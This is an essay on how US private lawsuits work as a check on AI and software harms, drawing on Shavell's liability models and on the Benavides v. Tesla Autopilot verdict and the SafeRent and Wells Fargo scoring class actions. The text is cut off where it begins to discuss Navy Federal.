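# Private lawsuits as a regulator of AI safety, and the harms they miss

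## How lawsuits regulate, and when theory says they fail

In the United States, people who believe an AI product has harmed them can sue the company that built it or the business that used it. Most of these suits are for torts, which are civil wrongs, other than breach of contract, for which the injured person can sue for compensation. People who think software turned them down for a job or an apartment because of their race or age sue under anti-discrimination statutes instead. In both kinds of suit, a court takes up the dispute after the harm, and any compensation goes to the people who sued.

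Such suits can also serve some of the purposes of a safety rule. A company that expects to pay for the injuries it causes has a reason to prevent them, and so does a competitor that sees it pay. The alternative is advance regulation, meaning rules that apply before harm occurs, such as licences, required tests and inspections. The United States has little such regulation for AI, so the strengths and weaknesses of private lawsuits matter more there than they otherwise would.

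### The expected cost of being sued

In the economic model in *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008), a company spends an amount x on care, the probability of an accident p(x) falls as x rises, and an accident does harm h. The total expected cost to society is then x + p(x)h. If the company must pay for all the harm it causes, its own expected cost is the same sum, so the level of care that is cheapest for the company also minimizes the cost to society.

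Suppose a product has a 2% chance of causing $10 million of harm, and $50,000 of testing would cut that chance to 1%. Testing reduces the expected harm from $200,000 to $100,000. A company that expects every victim to sue and win will test, since it spends $50,000 to save $100,000 in expected damages. If it expects victims to succeed only four times in ten, testing saves it just $40,000, less than the test costs, so it skips the test even though testing would prevent $100,000 of expected harm.

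Shavell's correction is to divide the damages by the chance that the defendant will have to pay them. In the example, damages for a $10 million harm would be $25 million. This is the economist's case for punitive damages, which are awarded on top of compensation to punish and deter. In practice, US courts reserve them for reckless or malicious conduct and do not calculate them from the chance that the defendant escapes liability.

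The rule the court applies also matters. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes whether or not it was careful. Under negligence, the usual rule, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Shavell shows that both rules can produce the right amount of care, provided courts set the standard correctly. But only strict liability also gives a careful company a reason to do less of a risky activity, because under negligence it pays nothing for the harm that still occurs. For an AI developer, the amount of activity might be the number of people who use a model or the number of tasks it performs.

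### What the injured person has to prove

A negligence claim has four elements: duty, breach, causation and damage.

Duty means that the defendant owed the plaintiff reasonable care, which is often easy to establish in cases of physical injury. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024), which covers how US tort law applies to the most capable general-purpose models, explains that a company owes this duty to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, customers or not. Breach means that the defendant's conduct fell short of that care. Courts treat a defendant's failure to match industry practice or comply with a safety statute as strong evidence of negligence.

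Causation is harder to prove. The plaintiff must normally show that the breach more likely than not caused the injury. If a product causes 30% of the cases of an illness, and nobody can tell which ones, its maker may owe nothing to any patient, because each patient's illness more likely had another cause. The injury must also have been foreseeable. When a third person misuses a product, courts ask whether the maker could have foreseen the misuse, and they reach different answers. Van der Merwe and colleagues compare AI misuse with mass shootings, where states have taken quite different approaches to the liability of gun manufacturers.

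Damage means an actual loss of a kind that courts compensate, such as a broken leg or a burned house. It usually does not include election interference or a general decline in the quality of public information.

A plaintiff can also sue under product liability, over a flaw in one item, a missing warning, or a design defect that affects the whole product line. Since every copy of a program is the same, suits over software mostly concern design and warnings. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe product liability as a mixture of strict and negligence-like standards that varies from state to state, though lawyers often call it strict. When they wrote, in May 2024, few courts had considered whether software is a product, and the most common answer was that it is not, unless it is part of a physical one. Suits against social media and chatbot companies have since put the question to more judges.

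Intent to discriminate is hard to prove when a decision was based on a score, and there may have been none. A disparate impact claim needs no proof of intent and relies on a practice's unequal results for a protected group. Suppose hiring software passes 100 of 200 white applicants and 30 of 100 Black applicants. The selection rates are 50% and 30%, a ratio of 0.6. Federal guidelines from 1978 treat a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, as evidence of adverse impact, as a rule of thumb. The software would have had to pass 40 of the Black applicants to meet that threshold.

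A low ratio does not settle the case. The employer can reply that the screening is job-related and necessary for the business, and the applicant can answer that a less discriminatory method would serve as well. A rejected applicant could not calculate the ratio alone, because that requires the results for all applicants.

### From complaint to settlement

Plaintiffs can get those results through discovery, the stage before trial at which each side must hand over relevant documents and testimony. They can also learn what else a company tested, and what its staff warned about and when. Some of this later becomes public in court filings or at trial, although judges often let companies keep commercially sensitive material sealed.

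Discovery is also expensive, like the rest of litigation. Several estimates that Shavell cites put the cost of the system, including the parties' own time, at a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives. When harms are small, that cost can keep lawsuits from deterring them. Suppose each customer will lose $500 unless the company spends $5 per customer on a precaution, and a suit costs $5,000. No customer sues, so the company doesn't spend the $5. If customers could credibly threaten to sue, the company would take the precaution, and nobody would be harmed or need to sue.

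In the US, class actions partly solve the problem of losses too small to sue over individually. In a class action, a few named plaintiffs represent many people with the same claim. Ten thousand losses of $500 make a $5 million case, and a lawyer who works for a share of the recovery may well take it. The case then depends heavily on class certification, the judge's decision that the claims are alike enough to be tried together. If the judge refuses, most of those people have claims too small to be worth pursuing alone. Federal age discrimination claims instead use a collective action, a group suit that each person must choose to join. Plaintiffs in federal court also need standing, which means they must have suffered a concrete injury and can't rely only on proof that a company broke a rule.

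When each plaintiff has suffered a serious injury, lawyers can afford to bring the cases separately. Courts with hundreds or thousands of such cases often hold a bellwether trial, an early trial of one case that helps gauge what similar cases are worth. The parties mostly use the result in settlement talks. The vast majority of viable tort claims settle before judgment, so judges have few opportunities to make new law, as van der Merwe and colleagues observe. A case can take years or even decades to reach a final judgment, and they add that the prospect of a long and costly fight can itself make a company behave better.

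If a settlement is for money alone, the company decides whether to change anything. A settlement may also include injunctive relief, a court order or settlement term that requires a defendant to change what it does. A private suit most resembles regulation when it leads to such relief, because the company must follow a specific rule and can be taken before a judge if it does not.

### Shavell's four factors

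*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1983, published in the *Journal of Legal Studies* in 1984) examines when a society should rely on lawsuits and when on safety rules. Later writers still use its comparison, which rests on four factors.

A company usually knows the risks of its own product better than a regulator does. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell (1983) shows that a regulator who cannot tell dangerous firms from safe ones has to set one standard suited to the average risk, so the safest firms spend too much on care and the most dangerous spend too little. Liability avoids this by leaving the decision to the firm, but that advantage disappears if the firm underestimates its own risk. Van der Merwe and colleagues worry that the AI companies most eager to release models may be the ones that most overrate their safety.

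A company is judgment-proof if it cannot pay all the damages it may owe, and the part it cannot pay does not deter it. Inspections and required tests work whether or not the company can pay damages.

**Whether the injurer may escape suit.** Shavell was thinking of health and environmental risks, where harm is often hard to trace to its source or spread thinly over many people. Many of the harms people fear from AI have the same features.

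**Administrative cost** favors liability, at least for rare accidents, because courts and lawyers cost money only when somebody is hurt, while a regulator has to supervise everyone all the time.

The model shows how far liability can weaken before it stops being useful. If q is the probability of a suit and y is the company's assets, the company now minimizes x + p(x) × q × min(h, y), where min(h, y) is the smaller of the harm and the assets. If suit is certain and the assets cover the harm, liability alone gives the best result. If q or y falls somewhat short, using both liability and regulation is best, and the regulator can set a lower standard than it would need without liability, because the threat of suit pushes the riskier firms above it. If q or y falls far enough, no firm does more than the regulation requires, and liability adds nothing. The model leaves out administrative cost,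 and nobody has measured q for AI harms, so a legislature cannot use it to determine which case applies to AI. It does show that combining lawsuits and regulation is usually better than choosing one.

Van der Merwe and colleagues reach much the same view on frontier AI. They would choose regulation over tort law if they could have only one, but they would keep tort law even under a strong regulator, partly because courts across many states are harder for a company to capture than one agency. Critics reply that courts write bad rules for technical products.

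### Six questions for any case

Shavell's factors describe whole categories of activity. Breaking them into smaller questions makes them easier to apply to a single harm. This is especially true of the chance of escaping suit, which depends on several separate obstacles to suing.

1. **Do the injured notice the harm?** A tenant whom a landlord rejects may not know that a score was involved.
2. **Can they trace it?** A person who loses a bank password to a thief may never learn that the thief used AI, let alone whose.
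3. **Does the law give them a claim?** They need a duty or a statute on their side and a loss that courts recognize.
4. **Is the case worth a lawyer's time?** This is administrative cost as the plaintiff meets it. A good claim for $500 is still a claim for $500.
5. **Can the defendant pay?** If not, a victory in court may compensate few of the victims and deter little.
6. **Did conduct change?** Liability leaves the choice of precautions to the company that knows the product, so the test is what the company then does.

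The last question matters more than it may seem to. Shavell points out that ordinary insurance can compensate accident victims far more cheaply than courts can. If compensation were the only aim, society would do better to drop the liability system and buy insurance. The justification for the extra expense is that the threat of suit makes people take more care. Whether it does is also the hardest of the six questions to answer, because a company that changes a product after a lawsuit may be responding to bad press, a new statute or its own engineers.

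### US and EU law in December 2026

As of early December 2026, Congress has passed no law on the safety of frontier AI. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, December 4, 2026) counts three serious proposals: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, which Hashim and colleagues describe as in effect the Trump administration's current approach. A White House task force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. So developers face some federal pressure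 before harm occurs, but no federal frontier AI statute lets injured people sue. One House Democrat has floated a draft that would make suits against developers easier, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

State law goes further, though mainly on disclosure. California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. It followed the governor's veto of a stricter bill, SB 1047, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), injured people cannot sue for violations, and only the attorney general can recover penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation. Employees can sue over retaliation for whistleblowing. New York's RAISE Act takes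 effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, states that it creates no private right of action and allows the attorney general to seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Both statutes preserve existing remedies, so an injured person can still bring a tort suit, and the disclosures may help. Lily Li, a lawyer quoted in IAPP's *With SB 53, California puts AI disclosure requirements on the map*, expects consumers to use them as evidence of unfair or deceptive practices.

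The European Union uses both tools. Since August 2, 2026, the AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers. In 2025, the Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove fault in claims over AI. That leaves the revised Product Liability Directive, which makes manufacturers liable for defective products regardless of fault. It covers software and AI, and victims can recover damages for psychological harm, as Inside Privacy explains. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*, it also eases the burden of proof, widens the duty to disclose evidence and applies to products that reach the market after December 8, 2026. Member states have until December 9 to write the new rules into national law, and many are behind. In June, Jones Day's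 *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that only about a third had published draft bills. The delay matters to victims because a person generally cannot enforce an EU directive against a private company until the national legislature has acted.

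## A fatal crash with Autopilot engaged: Benavides v. Tesla

*Benavides v. Tesla* is a federal product liability suit over a 2019 crash in Florida that killed one person and severely injured another. In August 2025, a Miami jury held Tesla partly responsible, and the company owes about $243 million unless an appeals court decides otherwise.

Tort law handles this kind of harm better than any other kind of AI harm. The injury was sudden and physical. The victims could identify the car and its maker, every court recognizes death as a loss, and Tesla can afford to pay. The car had also recorded the crash, although the plaintiffs needed more than five years to get the recording.

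### The crash and the claims

On the evening of April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving his Model S in Key Largo with Autopilot switched on. Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, steers and controls the car's speed, but the driver must keep watching the road. McGee dropped his phone and bent to look for it. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit an SUV parked on the shoulder. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. She died, and he survived with severe injuries.

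Angulo and the Benavides Leon family first sued McGee, who settled. The family sued Tesla on April 22, 2021, according to the CarComplaints article *Benavides v. Tesla*. Their case began in a Florida state court and later moved to federal court, where one jury heard it together with Angulo's suit against Tesla.

The plaintiffs alleged three design defects and a failure to warn drivers adequately. Autopilot had no geofence, a software limit that would have kept it from running on roads it was not designed for. It monitored the driver's attention through the steering wheel rather than with a camera. The car's automatic emergency braking did not respond to obstacles outside its lane, such as an SUV on the shoulder.

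Florida courts test for a design defect in two ways. They consider whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect, or they weigh the design's risks against its benefits. Tesla's marketing was relevant to the first test because consumers' expectations depend partly on what they have heard, so the judge admitted statements about Autopilot by Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive. According to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million*, the plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Brett Schreiber, argued that even the name "Autopilot" was misleading. The marketing was not the strongest part of the case, because McGee had never heard Musk's statements and knew that the car would not stop for a stop sign.

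In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) argued that McGee alone was to blame. It said he was speeding in the dark, overrode the cruise control by keeping his foot on the accelerator, and ran a stop sign while feeling around for his phone. McGee admitted that he would not have crashed if he had been paying attention. Tesla added that no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented the crash, which matters because Florida courts judge a design by the state of the art when the product was made. One of the plaintiffs' experts testified that he drives a Model S and considers it the best car he has ever had.

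The same defense still works in other investigations. In 2026, the National Transportation Safety Board found that a driver who crashed into a Texas family's home and killed a grandmother had overridden Autopilot by fully pressing the accelerator, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*.

But a driver's carelessness does not clear the manufacturer if the manufacturer could foresee it. Tesla admitted that it knew of eight other collisions in which an inattentive driver had been using Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot. The judge let the jury hear about these and about crashes listed in a report by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency for car safety. She told jurors to treat the crashes only as evidence of what Tesla knew, not as proof of a defect.

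### How the plaintiffs recovered the crash data

A Tesla's crash records are hard to read without the company's help. Fortune (2018) reported that federal investigators faced the same obstacle after another fatal crash, in California, because the car stored its data in a format that only Tesla could open.

The key record in the Florida case was a "collision snapshot" showing what the car's cameras had detected. In *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, Thadani and Siddiqui of the *Washington Post* used court records and interviews to trace what happened to it. Immediately after the impact, the car uploaded the snapshot to Tesla's servers, which automatically confirmed receipt. Moments later the car marked its own copy for deletion, which was standard practice. An Autopilot engineer testified that somebody at Tesla had probably deleted the server copy too, but Tesla later said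 in court that the data had been on its servers all along.

About two months after the crash, a Florida Highway Patrol investigator took the wrecked car's media unit, which sits behind the central screen, and its Autopilot control unit, which held the snapshot, to a Tesla service center. A technician copied some data from the media unit and told the investigator that it was corrupted. The technician later attested that he had never powered on the Autopilot unit. Tesla withdrew that testimony after finding evidence that the unit had been transmitting data during the visit. According to one of the plaintiffs' experts, switching the unit on could have started updates that put the snapshot at risk.

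The plaintiffs spent years asking Tesla for the snapshot, through discovery and otherwise, and by 2024 they were preparing for trial without it. Then they found that the Highway Patrol still had both units, and they hired a hacker known online as greentheonly, who had long extracted data from damaged Teslas. Tesla proposed powering on the Autopilot unit to check its contents. The hacker refused because he thought that could destroy the evidence. The two sides eventually agreed to let him work from a forensic copy. In October 2024, at a Starbucks near Miami's airport, he found the data marked for deletion and the confirmation that Tesla had received it within minutes of starting.

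He used the data to make an annotated video that was shown to the jury. In it, the car detects a vehicle about 170 feet ahead and a pedestrian at about 116 feet, and plans a path straight through the parked SUV. At 62 mph, those detections came 1.9 and 1.3 seconds before impact. Tesla's lawyer said the video helped the company because it showed that an attentive driver could have reacted. The plaintiffs said the car had detected the danger and failed to warn McGee. But with so little time left, a warning might not have saved anyone. The geofence and driver monitoring therefore seem more important than the plaintiffs' reading of the video would suggest, since either could have worked before McGee reached the intersection.

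The fact that the data was missing for years may have hurt Tesla more than what the data showed. Judge Beth Bloom found insufficient evidence that Tesla had withheld it intentionally, but she ordered the company to reimburse what the plaintiffs had spent on recovering it. She also ruled that the missing data could not justify punitive damages, though the plaintiffs' lawyers could still tell the jury in closing that it showed Tesla's "consciousness of guilt" about the alleged defects. One of the plaintiffs' experts told the press afterwards that she thought the jury had awarded punitive damages because of a cover-up, and Tesla quotes her in asking for a new trial. A person familiar with the company's thinking told Thadani and Siddiqui that the dispute probably had a significant effect on the verdict. Neither source was in the jury room, but it is unusual for sources on both sides to agree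 on this.

Future plaintiffs may have a harder time getting crash data. The hacker says that Tesla has since tightened access to it, and that he could no longer extract it from a newly crashed car.

### What Tesla owes

The jury deliberated for less than a day. It set the plaintiffs' total losses at $129 million, a figure reported by Hoodline (2026). About $59 million of that was for the death of Benavides Leon and $70 million was for Angulo, whose lawyers had asked for $54 million. The jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla, as a blog post from Marquette University Law School explains. Tesla owes only its own share of the compensation:

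- $129 million × 0.33 = $42.6 million in compensatory damages ($19.5 million to the estate and $23.1 million to Angulo)
- $42.6 million + $200 million in punitive damages = $242.6 million

Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement, much less than the verdict against it, according to Fortune's *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict* (2025). The plaintiffs say they also refused a confidential offer from Tesla because they wanted the public to know what had happened.

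Tesla's total bill is 5.7 times its share of the harm. Under Shavell's rule, that multiple would be right for a company that expected to pay in about 18% of such cases. Before this trial, Tesla had won two Autopilot cases in court and settled at least four others, so a low figure is not absurd. But the settlement amounts are not public.

### The appeal

Tesla asked Judge Bloom in August 2025 to throw out the verdict, order a new trial or cut the award. In February 2026 she refused, writing that the evidence "more than supported" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments. Tesla then appealed to the US Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit.

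The punitive damages look like the most vulnerable part of the judgment. Florida requires clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence, and Tesla argues that its conduct fell far short of that standard. It relies on *Tesla v. Banner*, a 2025 decision in which a Florida appeals court rejected punitive damages on what Tesla calls a materially identical record. Tesla also argues that if any punitive award survives, Florida law caps it at three times the compensatory damages and the Constitution limits it to an amount equal to the compensatory damages.

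| If the appeals court... | Compensatory | Punitive | Tesla pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| leaves the judgment alone | $42.6m | $200m | $242.6m |
| applies the state cap | $42.6m | $127.7m | $170.3m |
| accepts Tesla's constitutional limit | $42.6m | $42.6m | $85.1m |
| strikes the punitive damages | $42.6m | $0 | $42.6m |
| rejects liability altogether | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Tesla also wants the compensatory damages reduced, which would lower most of these totals.

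Several groups filed briefs supporting Tesla on July 9, 2026. Florida's attorney general, joined by Alabama's and Georgia's, asked the court to void the verdict or at least apply the cap, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The Washington Legal Foundation's *Benavides v. Telsa, Inc* (2026) challenges only the punitive award. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and three other business groups make the most general argument in their *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026). They contend that Tesla is being punished for adding one safety feature without adding several more, and that manufacturers will respond by adding none. They also point out that the missing features had drawbacks, since a car that brakes for objects outside its lane will sometimes brake when there is no obstacle, and the car behind may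 hit it.

The point about braking is a good one, and a jury looking at one terrible crash may underrate that sort of trade-off. The prediction about innovation is less convincing for Tesla. Musk has said that the company's more advanced driver-assistance product is the difference between Tesla being worth a lot and being worth basically nothing. A company that believes this will not abandon the technology over $243 million, though a smaller manufacturer might.

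The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) still listed the appeal as pending in August 2026, and there was no sign of a ruling by early December.

### The recall came before the verdict

NHTSA was investigating Autopilot while the suit was in the courts. The family sued a few months before the investigation began, but the agency was the first to get the product changed.

| Date | Lawsuit | NHTSA |
|---|---|---|
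| April 2019 | Crash in Key Largo | |
| April 2021 | Family sues Tesla | |
| June 2021 | | Orders companies to report crashes involving driver-assistance systems |
| August 2021 | | Opens an investigation after Teslas using Autopilot hit parked emergency vehicles |
| December 2023 | | Tesla recalls about two million cars |
| April 2024 | | Closes the investigation and opens another into whether the recall was enough |
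| August 2025 | Jury finds Tesla 33% responsible | |

The recall was a software update that Tesla sent over the air. It added more prominent alerts and further checks on whether the driver was paying attention. Tesla did not accept NHTSA's analysis but agreed to the recall. The update partly addressed the plaintiffs' complaint about driver monitoring, but it did not add the geofence they said the car needed, so drivers could still use Autopilot on ordinary roads. There is no sign that the Benavides suit prompted the recall.

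A recall also reaches people whom a damages award does not. The manufacturer must notify owners and fix the defect for free, according to NHTSA's *Motor Vehicle Safety Defects and Recalls*. The Miami judgment awarded damages to two sets of plaintiffs but included no injunction, so it did not require Tesla to change any car. Don Slavik, a lawyer with other cases pending against Tesla, took the jury's message to be "change what you're doing," but he expected Tesla to change only after more verdicts.

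More than six years passed between the crash and the verdict. Tesla typically releases new software several times a year, so the jury was judging a version that had been replaced many times and that hardly anyone still drove. The verdict is useful to a company deciding what to build next mainly as a warning about cost. It gives little guidance on design, especially since Florida law required the jury to apply the standards of 2019.

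NHTSA acted faster than the lawsuit, but its recall also came only after people had died. Mashaw and Harfst (2017) see this as typical of the agency, which they think has adapted to a legal culture in which people distrust rules imposed in advance but accept penalties afterwards.

Lawsuits and regulation also help each other. In the Miami trial, crashes that Tesla had reported to NHTSA became evidence of what the company knew. A lawsuit can also help the agency by uncovering a defect it has missed.

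### Do lawsuits lead to recalls?

Reynolds (2017), in *The Role of Private Litigation in the Automotive Recall Process*, examined how often information travels in that second direction. The Center for Justice & Democracy, which campaigns for access to the courts, summarizes the main result in *Litigation's Safety Role* (2019): recalls that came after litigation were on average four times larger than other recalls. The vast majority also involved more dangerous defects, in parts more likely to be critical to occupants' safety.

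Reynolds also looked closely at six recalls that followed lawsuits, including those over Takata airbags and over General Motors and Chrysler ignition switches. Reynolds found that the lawyers had used discovery and hired experts to take parts apart, and had uncovered defects whose existence or extent manufacturers, regulators and the public had not known about.

The case studies are better evidence than the average. Lawyers choose cases in which a defect has badly hurt many people, and such defects would lead to large recalls even if nobody sued. A fourfold difference in size therefore does not show that the lawsuits caused the recalls. The six cases show how a suit can lead to a recall, but not how often that happens, because Reynolds picked them from recalls that came after litigation. A fair test would also need to include suits that exposed a defect but led to no recall.

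Many of those suits would be hard to find, because confidential settlements and court orders can prevent regulators and the public from seeing what the lawyers learned. If Angulo and the Benavides Leon family had accepted Tesla's confidential offer, the collision snapshot might also have stayed out of public view.

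## Rental and loan scores: SafeRent, Wells Fargo and Navy Federal

A person who loses an apartment or a mortgage because of a biased score usually sees only an ordinary rejection, whereas everyone involved in the Key Largo crash knew that something had gone wrong. The bias appears when someone compares the results for thousands of applicants, and the company that holds those results has little reason to publish them.

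Three class actions show how far plaintiffs can get when they sue over such a harm. Renters who sued SafeRent Solutions, a tenant-screening company, obtained a settlement that restricts its scores. Mortgage applicants who sued Wells Fargo failed to win class certification, so their claims must go to trial one by one. Applicants who sued Navy Federal Credit Union may still seek a court order on behalf of a class, but not damages. All three cases came to depend on disparate impact, which concerns a practice's unequal results rather than its intent. The outcomes differed mostly because some plaintiffs could tie one score to each rejection better than others could.

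### SafeRent: a score that left out the voucher

SafeRent sells landlords a score for each rental applicant. According to Cohen Milstein's *Louis, et al. v. SafeRent Solutions, et al*, an account by the renters' law firm, the score draws on credit history, including debts unrelated to rent. Landlords cannot adjust the score.

The renters' main complaint was about housing vouchers. A voucher is a public subsidy that a housing authority pays directly to the landlord, and on average it covers more than 73% of the rent. On an apartment that costs $2,000 a month, the authority would pay about $1,460 and the tenant about $540. The tenant's credit history helps predict whether the $540 will be paid, but it has almost no bearing on the rest. SafeRent's formula did not account for this, so a voucher holder with old credit card debts could get the same low score as someone who had to pay the whole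 $2,000.

The renters argued that a score based partly on credit history would reproduce racial gaps in credit scores and keep Black and Hispanic voucher holders out of housing they could afford. Cohen Milstein cites an Urban Institute study that put the median credit score in October 2021 at 612 for Black consumers, 661 for Hispanic consumers and 725 for white consumers.

Mary Louis, Monica Douglas and a local nonprofit, the Community Action Agency of Somerville, sued in May 2022 under the federal Fair Housing Act and Massachusetts law. Federal credit reporting law requires a landlord who rejects an applicant because of a screening report to tell the applicant and name the company that supplied it. This gave Louis and Douglas an advantage over many people whom software turns down, although the notice does not show how other renters fared.

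SafeRent argued that it only supplied scores and that landlords decided whom to accept. In July 2023, Judge Angel Kelley refused to dismiss the Fair Housing Act claims. At this stage, a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and asks whether they would amount to a violation. The renters had alleged that property owners relied solely on the score and that the scores had a disparate impact on Black and Hispanic applicants. Kelley held that these allegations were enough for the claims against SafeRent to proceed, even though it is not a landlord. She also let the claims against one landlord, Metropolitan Management Group, go forward, but dismissed the claims under a state consumer protection statute.

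The ruling put legal pressure on SafeRent, the company that could fix the problem. If only landlords could be liable, renters would have to sue them one at a time over a formula that the landlords hadn't written and couldn't change.

The case settled before the allegations were tested at trial. In the settlement, which Kelley approved in November 2024, SafeRent agreed to pay $2.275 million and accept five years of limits on scoring applicants who use vouchers. An outside organization must validate any new score for these applicants. The *Final Approval Order* (U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts, 2024) keeps the case under the court's supervision for five years after SafeRent confirms that it has changed its practices, so either side can bring disputes back there.

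Outside validation is the settlement term closest to advance regulation, because it applies before a new score can hurt anybody. Cohen Milstein calls the settlement a baseline that screening companies nationwide should follow. Other companies may follow it to avoid a suit, but it does not bind them.

The settlement covered two classes of applicants who had used a publicly funded voucher to seek housing in Massachusetts and been turned down by a landlord because of their SafeRent Score. The income-based class included all such applicants from May 25, 2021, regardless of race. The race-based class included only Black and Hispanic applicants and began a year earlier. Massachusetts prohibits housing discrimination against people who receive rental assistance, so the income-based claim did not depend on racial statistics. Neither class included renters without vouchers or voucher holders in other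 states.

SafeRent admitted no wrongdoing. No court decided whether its scores had a disparate impact, whether the company could justify them, or whether a less discriminatory score would have predicted unpaid rent just as well. Kelley certified the classes only for settlement, and her order bars anyone from using that certification against SafeRent as evidence that a court could certify them for trial. If the company had fought certification, it could have argued that landlords differed in how much weight they gave the score. The next renters to sue will therefore have a useful ruling on what they need to allege, but no findings from this case to help them prove it.

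### What a class must have in common

Wells Fargo and Navy Federal did fight certification. Both disputes were largely about commonality, a requirement in Rule 23 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. The plaintiffs must identify a question whose answer would settle something central to every class member's claim at once. A question such as "Did the bank discriminate?" applies to everybody, but it does not establish commonality if the answer could be yes for one applicant and no for the next.

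The Supreme Court set the modern standard in *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), a sex discrimination suit over millions of employment decisions that local managers had made using their own judgment. The Court found nothing that tied the reasons for those decisions together, and therefore no common answer to why each woman had been disfavored. Statistics showing that women did worse overall did not provide that answer.

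The same opinion left room for class actions where an employer gives every applicant the same biased test, because the test provides the common answer. Scoring software is much like such a test. In principle, it should make class actions easier than they were when a thousand managers each made their own judgments, but Wells Fargo's system shows why it may not.

### Wells Fargo: 14,000 rules and a human underwriter

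Eight Black and Hispanic mortgage applicants accused Wells Fargo of "digital redlining", a reference to the old practice of refusing loans in minority neighborhoods. They blamed what they called the CORE/ECS underwriting system. The bank replied that no such system existed and described several separate tools. The plaintiffs did not dispute the description, which appears in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Class Certification* (2025). An application passed through the tools roughly as follows:

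1. CORE, a workflow program, stored the application and the credit report and guided staff through the process. It made no lending decisions.
2. The Enhanced Credit Score (ECS) turned items such as those on the credit report into a number, which corresponded to a credit risk class. Each class grouped applicants with a similar risk of default. Wells Fargo had one version for government loans and another for conventional ones.
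3. The Risk Engine applied the bank's lending rules and assigned the credit risk class for the proposed loan. One rule, for example, set a minimum credit score of 700 for certain fixed-rate loans. The largest component, called Get Risk Decision, contained 14,000 rules and more than 1,300 data attributes.
4. A human underwriter looked at the results and approved or denied the loan. The bank told underwriters that the Risk Engine never overrode their judgment.

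According to a Wells Fargo declaration, each ECS model fitted on two or three sheets of paper, used no artificial intelligence, and could be calculated by hand.

The plaintiffs expected their proposed classes to contain at least 119,100 people. They limited the damages classes to minority applicants whom an automated system had approved but Wells Fargo had then denied. That system could be ECS, the bank's own system for home equity loans, or an outside one such as Fannie Mae's. That limit made the members look creditworthy, but it also weakened the theory of the case, because it is hard to see how ECS caused the denial of an applicant it had approved.

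Their expert, Amanda Kurzendoerfer, used regression analysis to compare minority and white applicants and found a statistically significant gap in approval rates after controlling for key underwriting factors. The bank's expert, Marsha Courchane, did not substantially dispute the calculation. She said that such a gap almost always appears on average, and that only a review of individual files could show whether the bank had wrongly denied a loan.

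Judge James Donato refused to certify any class in August 2025. He accepted that the gap existed, but found no evidence that the scoring system had caused it. Under the Fair Housing Act, plaintiffs must meet a demanding standard, "robust causality", when linking a specific policy to the unequal result. The plaintiffs said that Wells Fargo had found three inputs to ECS that might be proxies for race: serious negative marks on a credit report, the average number of months in the applicant's credit file, and recent credit inquiries. They also argued that even the bank could not identify what was driving the disparity. Donato replied that the plaintiffs, not the bank, had to identify the cause.

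Suppose 1,000 white applicants and 1,000 minority applicants have the same incomes, debts and credit records. A bank approves 800 of the white applicants and 740 of the minority applicants. It has denied 260 minority applicants, 60 more than it would have at the white rate. From these figures, we can infer that something went wrong for about 60 people, but not who they were or which part of the process was responsible. Any one of the 260 was still most likely denied for ordinary reasons.

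The plaintiffs answered part of this by arguing that a court could first decide whether the policy was unlawful and only later work out which applicants it had harmed. Donato found that the main precedent they relied on was no longer valid after *Dukes*. He also pointed out that the underwriters had discretion, as Wal-Mart's managers did in *Dukes*.

His ruling is more convincing on causation than on discretion. The scorecard was so simple that an expert could have recalculated every applicant's score without a factor such as recent credit inquiries, then counted how many minority applicants moved into a better risk class. The bank's records could have shown how much the class affected approvals. The plaintiffs produced no such analysis, though its results would have applied to the whole group whether or not an underwriter signed the final decision.

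Human discretion is a more troubling reason to refuse to certify a class, because a company could protect itself from class actions by adding a reviewer who almost always follows the score. The renters in Massachusetts avoided this problem at the pleading stage by alleging that landlords relied on SafeRent's score alone.

Donato's order left the eight named plaintiffs to pursue their own claims, subject to the bank's request for judgment without a trial. It did not decide whether Wells Fargo had discriminated. The other members of the proposed classes received nothing from the case and would have to sue for themselves. Federal age discrimination claims, such as those in the suit against the hiring software company Workday, can proceed as collective actions, which Donato noted use a more lenient test than class actions.

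### Navy Federal: a class for an injunction but not for damages

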